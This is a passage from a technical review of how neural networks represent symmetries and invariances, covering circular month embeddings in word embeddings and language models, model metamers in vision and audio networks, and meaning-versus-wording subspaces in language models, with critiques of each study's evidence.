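This puts January at (0.58, 0), April at (0, 0.58) and July at (−0.58, 0), with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. The curve is a circle rather than an ellipse because the cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue. This circle accounts for 44% of the variation among the months. A second circle of radius 0.41, on which the months go round twice, accounts for another 22%. Adding one of its coordinates to the first circle bends the ring into a saddle, which researchers have also seen in language models.

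Shifting every month forward by one rotates the first circle by 30 degrees and the second by 60. The embedding is therefore equivariant to the shift, and the distances between months are invariant to it.

The symmetry guarantees that the eigenvectors are waves, but which wave has the largest eigenvalue depends on the function $c$. Here it is the once-a-year wave, because months that are close together co-occur most often. This puts the months in calendar order on the leading circle, which the symmetry alone would not do.

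### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words and 2.72 billion tokens. The co-occurrences of months fitted a function that falls off exponentially with the interval between them, except for each month's co-occurrence with itself. The word embeddings formed the predicted circle, although the researchers left "May" out when they chose the axes because its other meaning distorts its position. Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, also arranged the months in a circle. Its representation of "May" was out of place when the word stood alone, but the distortion faded across the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

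The theory also covers sequences that don't wrap around. It predicts that the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, and they did in both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B. The curve for the word embeddings had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so heavily that the symmetry over time breaks down. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues also examined EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. The leading patterns varied slowly across the map, as predicted. In Gemma 2 2B, they set aside the strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names from the rest.

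Some of these comparisons test the theory more strictly than others. Karkada and colleagues computed their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of $M$. Once the counts for the months are nearly symmetric, a nearly circular embedding follows almost directly from the calculation, so the result mainly confirms the symmetry of the text. Gemma 2 2B is a more demanding test because its training involved no such matrix. However, the theory does not cover Gemma 2 2B, and Karkada and colleagues show the agreement mainly in plots. Even for word embeddings, the theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

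### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months appear together. They set every entry between two months in the matrix to the value expected by chance, then recomputed the embeddings. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they did not delete any text. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

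Their explanation is a latent variable, the time of year, which affects many words besides the months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In their model, word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time is fixed, averaging over the year gives

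$$P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big),$$

where $K$ is the average over the year of $g(t - t_i)\,g(t - t_j)$. The co-occurrence of two words therefore depends only on the difference between their favourite times, so the symmetry follows from the model and needs no separate assumption.

According to the model, the circle survives because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. January and February are still close together because they occur with similar words. This works only if the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the theory's simplest version would reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the erased ones.

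Two further experiments support this account. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle after the edit, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings aligned with those of the months, so the choice used some information about the calendar. But adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly. The experiments used only word embeddings, so showing the same robustness in a language model would require training one on text without the sentences that mention two different months.

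### Other groups

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result from shifts to other groups. They consider a group that acts on a set of words so that exactly one member of the group carries any given word to any other. They prove that if the matrix $M$ stays the same when any member of the group moves all the words at once, the coordinates of the words are entries of the group's irreps, the basic building blocks of its representations by matrices. For the twelve shifts of the months, the irreps are the Fourier modes, and the theorem recovers the circles.

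They repeated the calculation for the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. A function of the interval alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the month entries. In the four leading dimensions, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

The new example is music, using the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion reflects the notes and exchanges major with minor. Together these operations form a dihedral group, with the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon. The order of a rotation and a reflection usually matters, so some of the group's irreps are 2-by-2 matrices rather than single numbers. The theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal size, one for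 the major chords and one for the minor.

Storan and colleagues counted chords in 371 Bach chorales. A matrix with full symmetry, which has 19 free values instead of 300, explained 82.2% of the variation in the counts. Dropping inversion added seven free values but raised this only to 83.0%. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The predicted positions in the leading plane had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones.

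The leading wave has frequency 5, so a step of one semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. C therefore lies next to G, and the chords form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The months and the major chords are both sets of twelve with a shift symmetry, but their leading circles are ordered differently because different intervals are common in the texts.

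The third example is the night sky. Earlier researchers had found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's counterpart to sine and cosine waves. The simplest of these reproduce the sphere itself, and finer ones should appear in additional dimensions. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, the best match to the simplest harmonics had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

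The link from text to model is weaker here than for the months. General Wikipedia text showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky. Storan and colleagues then examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the relation was statistically significant. These gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but choosing books that already showed the relation partly produced this result. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much such text would match the model's 0.92. The explanation is therefore possible, but the model's actual training text remains unexamined. For Mistral Large 2 and a small chord model called ChordBERT, the researchers tested the symmetry on the models' activations instead of their training data. The activations had the predicted structure, but these tests do not show where it came from.

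### Whether the model computes with the circle

A model could contain a circle that follows from word counts without ever using it. Researchers test whether the model uses the circle by changing its activations and checking whether its answers change as the circle's geometry implies.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles representing the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions that required adding days or months to a starting point. They concluded that these circles are the fundamental unit of computation in the two tasks.

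Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model could turn the month circle by half a revolution. Instead, Feucht and colleagues found, it adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and later converts 14 into February. The evidence comes from the end of the question, at layer 18, where the model combines its two inputs:

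- The circle of months is present where the model reads the word "August". At the end of the question, it does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model has already combined the month and the number.
- Copying the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary sum made the model print the total, such as 14, or the total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never printed a month. Totals of 9 and 21, which both mean September, gave different numbers, whereas a position on a circle of twelve would be the same for both.
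- Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's feed-forward block, do most of the block's work on addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are a subset of these 28. They respond in cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If an intervention moves "August" to September's place on the circle, the answer should move by a month whether the model rotates the circle or just reads the number 9 from it. An effect on the answer therefore shows that the model gets information from the circle, but not that it adds by rotation. Feucht and colleagues provide strong evidence against rotation, but only for one model and one kind of question. They did not study subtraction or questions about the interval between two months. They also did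 not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and the circle could still play a part in that step.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between two days have any meaning in the same model. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so it behaved more like seven separate settings than a continuous scale. Moving the activations at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change.

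Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle reflects a continuous notion of time. Gupta and colleagues found that early hours shift a day's position slightly towards the day before, and late hours towards the day after. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards the next or previous day. This hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving the activations the same distance off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

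This result fits the explanation based on word statistics. The symmetry of the weekdays is a group of seven shifts, which fixes where the seven days lie but gives no meaning to the points between them. In the calendar year, by contrast, dates fill the gaps between months. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the embeddings of all 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

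## Generating inputs the model cannot tell apart

Researchers can also look for invariances without specifying a transformation first. They take one input and search for others that produce the same activations. Each result is a sample from that input's equivalence class, and inspecting the samples shows which differences don't affect the activations. The approach suits images and sounds, which vary continuously, but not language-model prompts, because different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state.

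### How to make a model metamer

A model metamer is a synthetic input optimised to produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a reference input. The name comes from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that a person cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, use the following procedure:

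1. Choose a layer and record its activations $A$ for a natural image or sound.
2. Start from random noise and record its activations $A'$ at the same layer.
3. Compute the relative mismatch, $\|A - A'\| / \|A\|$.
4. Change the noise slightly in the direction that lowers the mismatch fastest, without changing the network's weights. Repeat this 24,000 times.

The search approaches the target activations but never matches them exactly, so Feather and colleagues check each metamer against a million randomly chosen pairs of training examples. They keep it only if, on three measures, its match to the reference falls outside the range found among those pairs. The network must also give the metamer the same label as the reference. When information flows only forwards through a network, a match at one layer carries over to every later layer, but earlier layers can still differ.

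For $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$ and the reference (3, 4), the target value is 25. A search that starts at (1, 1) moves straight outwards and stops at about (3.54, 3.54), while one that starts at (−2, 0) stops at (−5, 0). Both points lie on the circle of radius 5. The search can find them without anyone first guessing that $f$ is invariant to rotation, but two points are not enough to show that the inputs with value 25 form a circle.

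### Whether people recognise the metamers

If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise an object, people would recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten image classifiers and 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds and chose a category. They identified the natural photographs about 89% of the time or better, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

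For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy at the last layers was close to chance. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Many late-layer metamers look like noise, and people's mistakes on them followed no reliable pattern. For two networks that recognise spoken words, listeners chose from 793 words, and their accuracy also fell sharply at late layers.

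Neither labelled training data nor a reliance on texture explains the failure. Metamers from late layers were also unrecognisable for four networks trained without labels and for two trained on images with altered textures, which make a network rely more on shape.

The test can show that a network's invariances differ from people's, but passing it is little evidence that they match. A network that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be almost identical to the originals. Early layers also typically discard little of the input, which is why people recognise metamers generated from them.

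The comparison is one-sided because nobody can compute a person's metamers in the same way, and people might have private invariances of their own. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network greatly reduce its private invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. That is a reason to doubt that people have them, but it isn't a measurement of people. They also suggest that the brain may keep details such as pose and speaker, separate from the identity of the object or word, and ignore them only when it makes a decision. People and networks would then differ in where they discard information as well as in what they discard.

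### Training networks with more recognisable metamers

Adversarial training, which exposes a network to small perturbations chosen to make it fail, most consistently made metamers easier for people to recognise. Every adversarially trained vision network that Feather and colleagues tested had more recognisable metamers than its ordinary counterpart, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from the networks' late layers less well than natural images.

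Robustness itself doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Across 26 vision networks, resistance to adversarial perturbations correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised the metamers, but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two variants of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The variant redesigned to reduce aliasing had much more recognisable metamers at its intermediate layers than the one whose first stage imitated the visual cortex.

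Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found that two adversarially trained networks with almost equal accuracy differed greatly in how well their invariances matched human perception. For each network, they started from noise and optimised an image to match a photograph's activations. They then asked people whether the image looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph 96% of the time for a ResNet18 and 39% for a VGG16. The ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was 80.8%, and 50.9% under attack, compared with 79.8% and 48.4% for the VGG16.

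In the same test, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet50. The question was easier than the one Feather and colleagues asked, so this result need not contradict their late-layer results. An image with roughly the right colours and outlines looks more like the photograph than like noise, even if nobody could name the object in it.

### Matching several networks at once

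Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of the other networks failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely those that other networks also recognised. Many of a network's invariances are therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these network-specific invariances.

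Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities by matching three or four networks at once. Their search adjusts the image to fit one network for a few steps, then moves on to the next. With ordinary convolutional networks, this produced recognisable metamers even at 80% depth, where single networks had failed. Ordinary vision transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking ones that scored low on recognisability. These scores came from classifiers and automatic image measures, whereas Feather and colleagues tested people.

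Lukas and colleagues expected the combined search to favour invariances that the task requires. But matching more activations also leaves fewer possible images. If an input must match (3, 4) on $x^2 + y^2$ alone, it can lie anywhere on a circle. If it must also match on $x^2 + 1.1y^2$, only (3, 4), (−3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, −4) remain. An ensemble metamer may therefore resemble the original simply because few other images match all the activations. Repeating the experiment with untrained networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

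### Excessive invariance

Some inputs that a network treats alike differ in ways that matter to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. For example, the correct answers at (0, 0) and (0, 2) differ because only the second point is more than 1 from the origin, but the earlier classifier that checks only whether $x$ exceeds 1 gives the same answer for both. Tests with small perturbations wouldn't detect the error, because the classifier's answer changes only if either point moves by more than 1.

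An ordinary adversarial example is the opposite failure, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the network's label. Feather and colleagues point out that fixing one failure doesn't fix the other. A network resists adversarial examples if it gives the reference's label to every input that people can't distinguish from the reference. It avoids excessive invariance if people can still recognise every input that it can't distinguish from the reference. The classifier in the example meets the first condition at (0, 2) for small changes, in the sense that its answer is stable, but it fails the second. (Its stable answer there is also wrong.)

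Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, report extreme invariance in graph neural networks, which process linked items such as research papers that cite one another. Each layer combines an item's features with a weighted sum of information from its neighbours, and different sets of neighbours can produce the same sum. With equal weights, for example, neighbours with the values 1 and 3 have the same effect as two neighbours with the value 2. Xu and colleagues make metamers by optimising either the features or the links while keeping the other fixed.

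They also count the independent directions in which a tiny step leaves a single item's activations unchanged. If the combined input has $d$ features and the layer responds to $r$ independent directions, the count is $d - r$. As with image classifiers, the count can be large before any training.

Xu and colleagues score a metamer by

$$CS = S\,M + (1 - S)(1 - M),$$

where $S$ is the similarity between its features (or links) and the original's, and $M$ is the share of items whose predicted label stays the same. A successful metamer keeps nearly all the labels, so $M$ is close to 1 and the score is close to $S$. A low score then means mainly that a search that started from random values ended far from the original.

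Xu and colleagues found such invariance in several standard designs, and metamers from deeper layers differed more from the original. Changing the architecture and the training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They interpret it as a gap between the networks' invariance and human-like invariance. This interpretation is harder to defend here than for photographs, because people can't readily perceive a paper described by a thousand features. The score uses mathematical similarity instead of human judgement.

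### Sampling realistic images

A noise-like metamer reveals that a network ignores certain changes, but the network may never meet such an image in use. The method of Rombach and colleagues restricts the samples to realistic images. They first train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code $\bar z$ and can rebuild the image from it. The code includes both what the network under study kept, its activations $z$, and what it discarded. An invertible network $t$ then separates the two:

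$$v = t(\bar z \mid z).$$

Training makes $v$ follow the same bell-shaped distribution whatever $z$ is, so $v$ contains only information missing from $z$. To sample the equivalence class, Rombach and colleagues hold $z$ fixed, draw $v$ at random, run $t$ backwards to get a new code, and decode it into an image. The network kept the features that stay the same across the samples and discarded those that vary.

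Rombach and colleagues applied this method to FaceNet, a face recognition model, by drawing 250 samples for each of 100 images. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more at deeper layers, as it should in a system that identifies people, but the samples kept the glasses at every layer. They concluded that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity.

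Another possible explanation is that the sampler produces faces like those in its training photographs. If glasses tend to accompany some other trait that FaceNet keeps, such as age, the samples could show glasses even if FaceNet discarded them. A further experiment makes this less likely. Rombach and colleagues edited one trait of a face at a time and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The output was especially sensitive to glasses and gender.

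They also examined an adversarial attack that made ResNet-101 label a Siamese cat as a mountain lion. The attack changed the activations most in the layers with the most invariance, and they concluded that invariance causes the vulnerability. But invariance increases with depth, and an attack's effect also grows as it spreads through the layers, so the correlation doesn't establish that invariance is the cause.

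This method can't produce noise-like metamers, even if the network has many, because it excludes unnatural images by design. It also learns the link between activations and images from examples, so researchers should check its samples as they would metamers, by running each one through the original network and measuring how closely its activations match the target activations.

### Changing the image as much as possible

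Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method that Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searches for images far from the reference. It usually studies a single unit, such as the output unit for "cup". Let $a$ be the activations at an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, and let $u$ be the unit's response. The search tries to make

$$\|a - a_{\text{ref}}\| \text{ large} \quad \text{and} \quad |u - u_{\text{ref}}| \text{ small}.$$

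These goals conflict, so the method favours images that no other candidate beats on both. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the lists that worked best. Because the search needs no gradients, researchers could also use it with recordings from living neurons, although Tausani and colleagues have only simulated such recordings.

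The researchers ran ten searches for each of 77 output units in an adversarially trained ResNet50. The reference for each unit was an image optimised to excite it as strongly as possible. On average, the resulting images were farther from the reference than the median distance between ImageNet photographs, but the units' responses also fell by 34%. Some fall was likely because the reference already produced close to the strongest response the researchers could find. Even so, allowing responses to fall by a third is a loose standard for invariance, and the result shows that the units still respond to the changed images, not that they ignore the change.

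When the search tried to change the pixels, it mostly altered brightness and contrast. Trying to change a middle layer altered texture and colour, and trying to change a late layer altered the pose or the number of objects. Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one, but the gap narrowed at deeper layers as recognition fell for the adversarially trained network and rose for the ordinary one. When a network was trained with another form of adversarial training, other networks recognised its images as well or better at deeper layers, so the decline isn't a general effect of adversarial training.

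The generator may explain part of this pattern. Tausani and colleagues noticed that the ordinary network's images lacked the fine, noise-like textures that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks. They concluded that the generator, which learned from natural images, strongly biases the search towards natural-looking results.

### What the search adds to the result

Every sample depends on the search as well as the network. In the circle example, the starting point determined where on the circle the search stopped. Similarly, when a layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, gradient descent moves the input only in directions that affect the layer's output, so the starting noise stays unchanged in every direction the layer ignores. A noisy metamer can therefore accurately show what a layer discards, but its noise comes from the starting point the researcher chose.

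A regulariser, an extra term that makes the search prefer certain inputs, can have a larger effect. Suppose the search on $x^2 + y^2$ mildly prefers points close to the reference (3, 4). It will usually end there, as if the function had no invariances. If the search prefers distant points, it will end near (−3, −4), even though the function is the same.

Nanda and colleagues tested this on trained networks with three searches. One had no regulariser, one was regularised towards smooth, natural-looking images, and one was regularised towards images that looked unlike the original. The table gives the share of results that looked closer to the original photograph than to the starting noise, according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

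| Network | Training | No regulariser | Natural-looking preferred | Unlike the original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The choice of regulariser can make the same network look fairly human-like or not human-like at all. Nanda and colleagues argue that this is the main reason earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers share people's invariances. In their experiments, changing the starting point made little difference to the scores.

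The last column probably overstates the problem. That search used LPIPS to push images away from the original, and LPIPS then scored the results, so low scores were almost guaranteed. People judged only the images made without a regulariser. Even on those images, the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 54% under LPIPS and 99.5% with people. LPIPS separates adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but its percentages don't estimate human judgements well.

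Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out the regulariser when comparing networks, because its preference for natural images can hide differences between the networks. Without a regulariser, the search still depends on its starting point and the rule for each step.

The best way to address this problem is to run the search from several starting points, with and without regularisers, and report how closely each result matches. Feather and colleagues did much of this. Adding a preference for smooth images made AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did, and tended to worsen the match. At one early layer, with the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers passed their checks. A natural-looking image that fails to match isn't in the equivalence class, so the checks limit how much a regulariser can make a network look better than it is.

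One unrecognisable image with closely matching activations is enough to show that the equivalence class contains such images, however it was found. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the class contains none, because the search method may be at fault. Feather and colleagues, for example, had trouble matching layers that set negative values to zero, because the gradient there is also zero and gives the search no direction. The search worked well only after they changed how it computed the gradient.

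Even with many searches, we can't learn what a typical member of the class looks like, because that depends on how we weight the possible inputs, much as a symmetry of data depends on the reference density. Noise-like images dominate if every arrangement of pixels counts equally, while natural images dominate if we weight images by how often cameras produce them. A search has its own weighting, which nobody chose and which is hard to calculate.

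The samples also come without a description, so Tausani and colleagues had to look at their images and choose words such as "texture" and "pose", labels they call approximate. Plotting a thousand points from the circle would make the rule obvious, but images made of 150,528 numbers can't be plotted that way.

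## Separating meaning from wording inside language models

To test whether a language model ignores wording, researchers collect sentences that people consider equivalent and look for directions in activation space along which those sentences barely differ. They have found directions that track meaning more closely than wording, but the separation is partial. The rest of the activations still affect the output, and some changes of meaning shift the activations along the best directions found so far less than a paraphrase does.

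### Examples in place of a group

A researcher can apply the same rotation to every image, reverse it, repeat it or make it as small as necessary, but paraphrasing has none of these properties. No formula paraphrases every sentence, and no rewording is infinitesimal, so there is no generator to solve for. Repeated rewording can also change the meaning. Replacing "simple" with "basic" and then "basic" with "crude" could pass as a paraphrase at each step, even though "simple" and "crude" mean different things. Exact invariance isn't available either, because different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state.

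The alternative is to define the invariance by examples. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) start from an anchor sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?" They then list rewordings of it, such as "Which language holds official status in France?", and separately list sentences with a different meaning. Some of these are on the same topic, such as a question about France's currency, and others are on a different one, such as a question about the longest river in South America.

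### A ratio of two variances

For each sentence, Dasgupta and colleagues record the hidden state of the last token at one layer and subtract the anchor's hidden state. The rewordings give a set of differences $\Delta z^{\text{w}}$ and the changes of meaning give another set, $\Delta z^{\text{m}}$. Each set has a covariance matrix:

$$S_{\text{w}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta z^{\text{w}}_i\,(\Delta z^{\text{w}}_i)^\top, \qquad S_{\text{m}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta z^{\text{m}}_j\,(\Delta z^{\text{m}}_j)^\top.$$

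For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S_{\text{w}}\,v$ is the average squared distance that rewording moves the hidden state along $v$. The method looks for directions in which meaning moves the state much further than wording does, so it maximises the ratio

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{m}}\,v}{v^\top (S_{\text{w}} + \varepsilon I)\,v}.$$

The small regulariser $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The best directions are the solutions $v$ of the generalised eigenvalue problem $S_{\text{m}}v = \lambda\,(S_{\text{w}} + \varepsilon I)\,v$ with the largest $\lambda$. Dasgupta and colleagues usually keep 32 of them. They call the projection of a hidden state onto these directions its invariant part and the rest its nuisance part.

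The regulariser can decide which direction comes first. Suppose the hidden state has only three dimensions, with these invented variances:

| Direction | Variance under rewording | Variance under change of meaning | Ratio, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Ratio, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |

Direction 2 is the useful one, because changes in meaning move the state a long way along it and changes in wording hardly move it at all. It ranks first with the larger regulariser. With the smaller one, direction 3 ranks first by a factor of ten, although the model barely uses it, only because no rewording in the sample moved the state along it.

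In a real model, most directions have zero measured variance under rewording. Dasgupta and colleagues fit a separate set of directions for each anchor, using ten rewordings and ten changes of meaning, while the hidden state of most of their models has 4,096 dimensions. Ten differences span at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 4,086 with a rewording variance of exactly zero. An eleventh paraphrase would probably shift the hidden state along some of them. In these dimensions the ratio is the variance under change of meaning divided by $\varepsilon$, so the rewordings don't affect the ranking among them. The paper gives $10^{-4}$ as an example value for $\varepsilon$, but whether that is large or small depends on the scale of the activations.

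The ten changes of meaning also limit the number of directions with a ratio above zero to at most ten. At least 22 of the 32 directions therefore have a ratio of zero and are no better than thousands of others. Dasgupta and colleagues found nearly the same results with 1, 10 and 32 directions, which fits the idea that the extra ones contribute little.

This limit also makes one of their comparisons puzzling. They measured how much of the difference between two groups' average hidden states lies outside the chosen directions. The share was typically below 1% for their method, but roughly 30% to 70% for the same number of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the data. Yet the ten directions with nonzero ratios are all combinations of the 20 differences used to find them, and 32 principal components of the same sentences would cover all such combinations. The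 principal components should therefore miss no more than those ten directions do. The gap must come from the 22 arbitrary directions or from a difference in how the researchers computed the two sets.

### Swapping one part of the hidden state

To test whether the model uses the invariant part, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced it with the invariant part of another sentence, the donor, and ran the remaining layers. They did the same with the nuisance part. Their data had 1,400 groups, each with one anchor, 20 rewordings and 20 changes of meaning. They used half the variants in each group to find the directions and the other half to test them. The nine models had 4 to 16 billion parameters.

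They measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the swap. If a model had split its probability 50:50 between two tokens, a divergence of 0.04 would correspond to a shift to about 64:36, 0.34 to about 85:15, and 1 to about 96:4. The table gives the range across models. For donors from another group, the range also covers the three groups that the paper lists.

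| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a changed meaning, same group | Donor comes from another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.03–0.05 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Nuisance | 0.12–0.15 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.01–0.11 |

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with the invariant part playing a causal role in how the model handles meaning. In a further test on 200 questions that require combining several facts, swapping the invariant part again had a larger effect than swapping the nuisance part, with divergences of 0.35 to 0.39 compared with 0.06 to 0.08.

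### What the swaps can show

Paraphrase donors have a small effect partly because of how the method chooses directions. It picks directions along which paraphrases differ little, so the swap replaces a set of numbers with almost the same numbers. In the three-dimensional example, a typical paraphrase differs from the anchor by 0.1 along direction 2, while a typical sentence with a changed meaning differs by 1. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Even if the later layers responded equally to every direction, the change of meaning would therefore have about 100 times the effect of the paraphrase. Testing on new paraphrases shows that the directions still separate the two kinds of sentence, but it doesn't remove this difference in size.

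Scaling the swaps to the same length and repeating them in randomly chosen subspaces would be useful controls. Dasgupta and colleagues report neither for the swaps. They compare their directions with principal components only when measuring the differences between groups and identifying which model produced a set of activations, and they use a random projection only in a plot of how well the nine models separate. By contrast, *Represented but misread* (2026), which steers language models along directions for authorship and truth, compares each steering direction with 50 random directions from the space where the activations vary most, and with 50 differences between random halves of the same class of texts.

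A swap within a subspace can also produce an effect that the model would never produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose neuron $a$ tracks the meaning of a sentence but no later layer uses it, while neuron $b$ affects the output but is zero for every normal sentence. The anchor has $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and the donor has $(1, 0)$. Swapping both neurons doesn't change the output. But swapping only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the anchor to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the output changes because $b$ is no longer zero. The paper argues that the same illusion can occur in higher-dimensional subspaces, because a large activation space probably contains many directions that the model hardly uses. A very small regulariser favours such directions.

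*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore compares swaps in a subspace with a swap of the whole state at the same place. It cites a case from the 2023 work in which patching one misleading direction cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire component raised it by 8%. It also notes other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful. Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the two parts separately, so their results don't rule out the illusion.

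Their results for the nuisance part are the clearest evidence against a clean separation. With a paraphrase as donor, swapping the nuisance part changed the output about three times as much as swapping the invariant part. In all nine models, paraphrase donors even had a slightly larger effect than donors from the same group with a different meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the nuisance part still contains some information about meaning. Alternatively, the next token may properly depend on wording, since a question and a command call for different continuations. In either case, the researchers extracted a part of the hidden state that stays nearly constant under rewording, but the model's output also depends on the rest of the state.

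A model's internal state can give the same reading for two wordings of an instruction even when the model's answers differ. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on five phrasings of one counting instruction whose correct answer was 10. The model answered 14 to one phrasing, 8 to two and 10 to two. Yet the researchers could read the same number, 10, from the hidden state before layer 26 for both the phrasing that led to 14 and one that led to 10.

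### Invariant atoms

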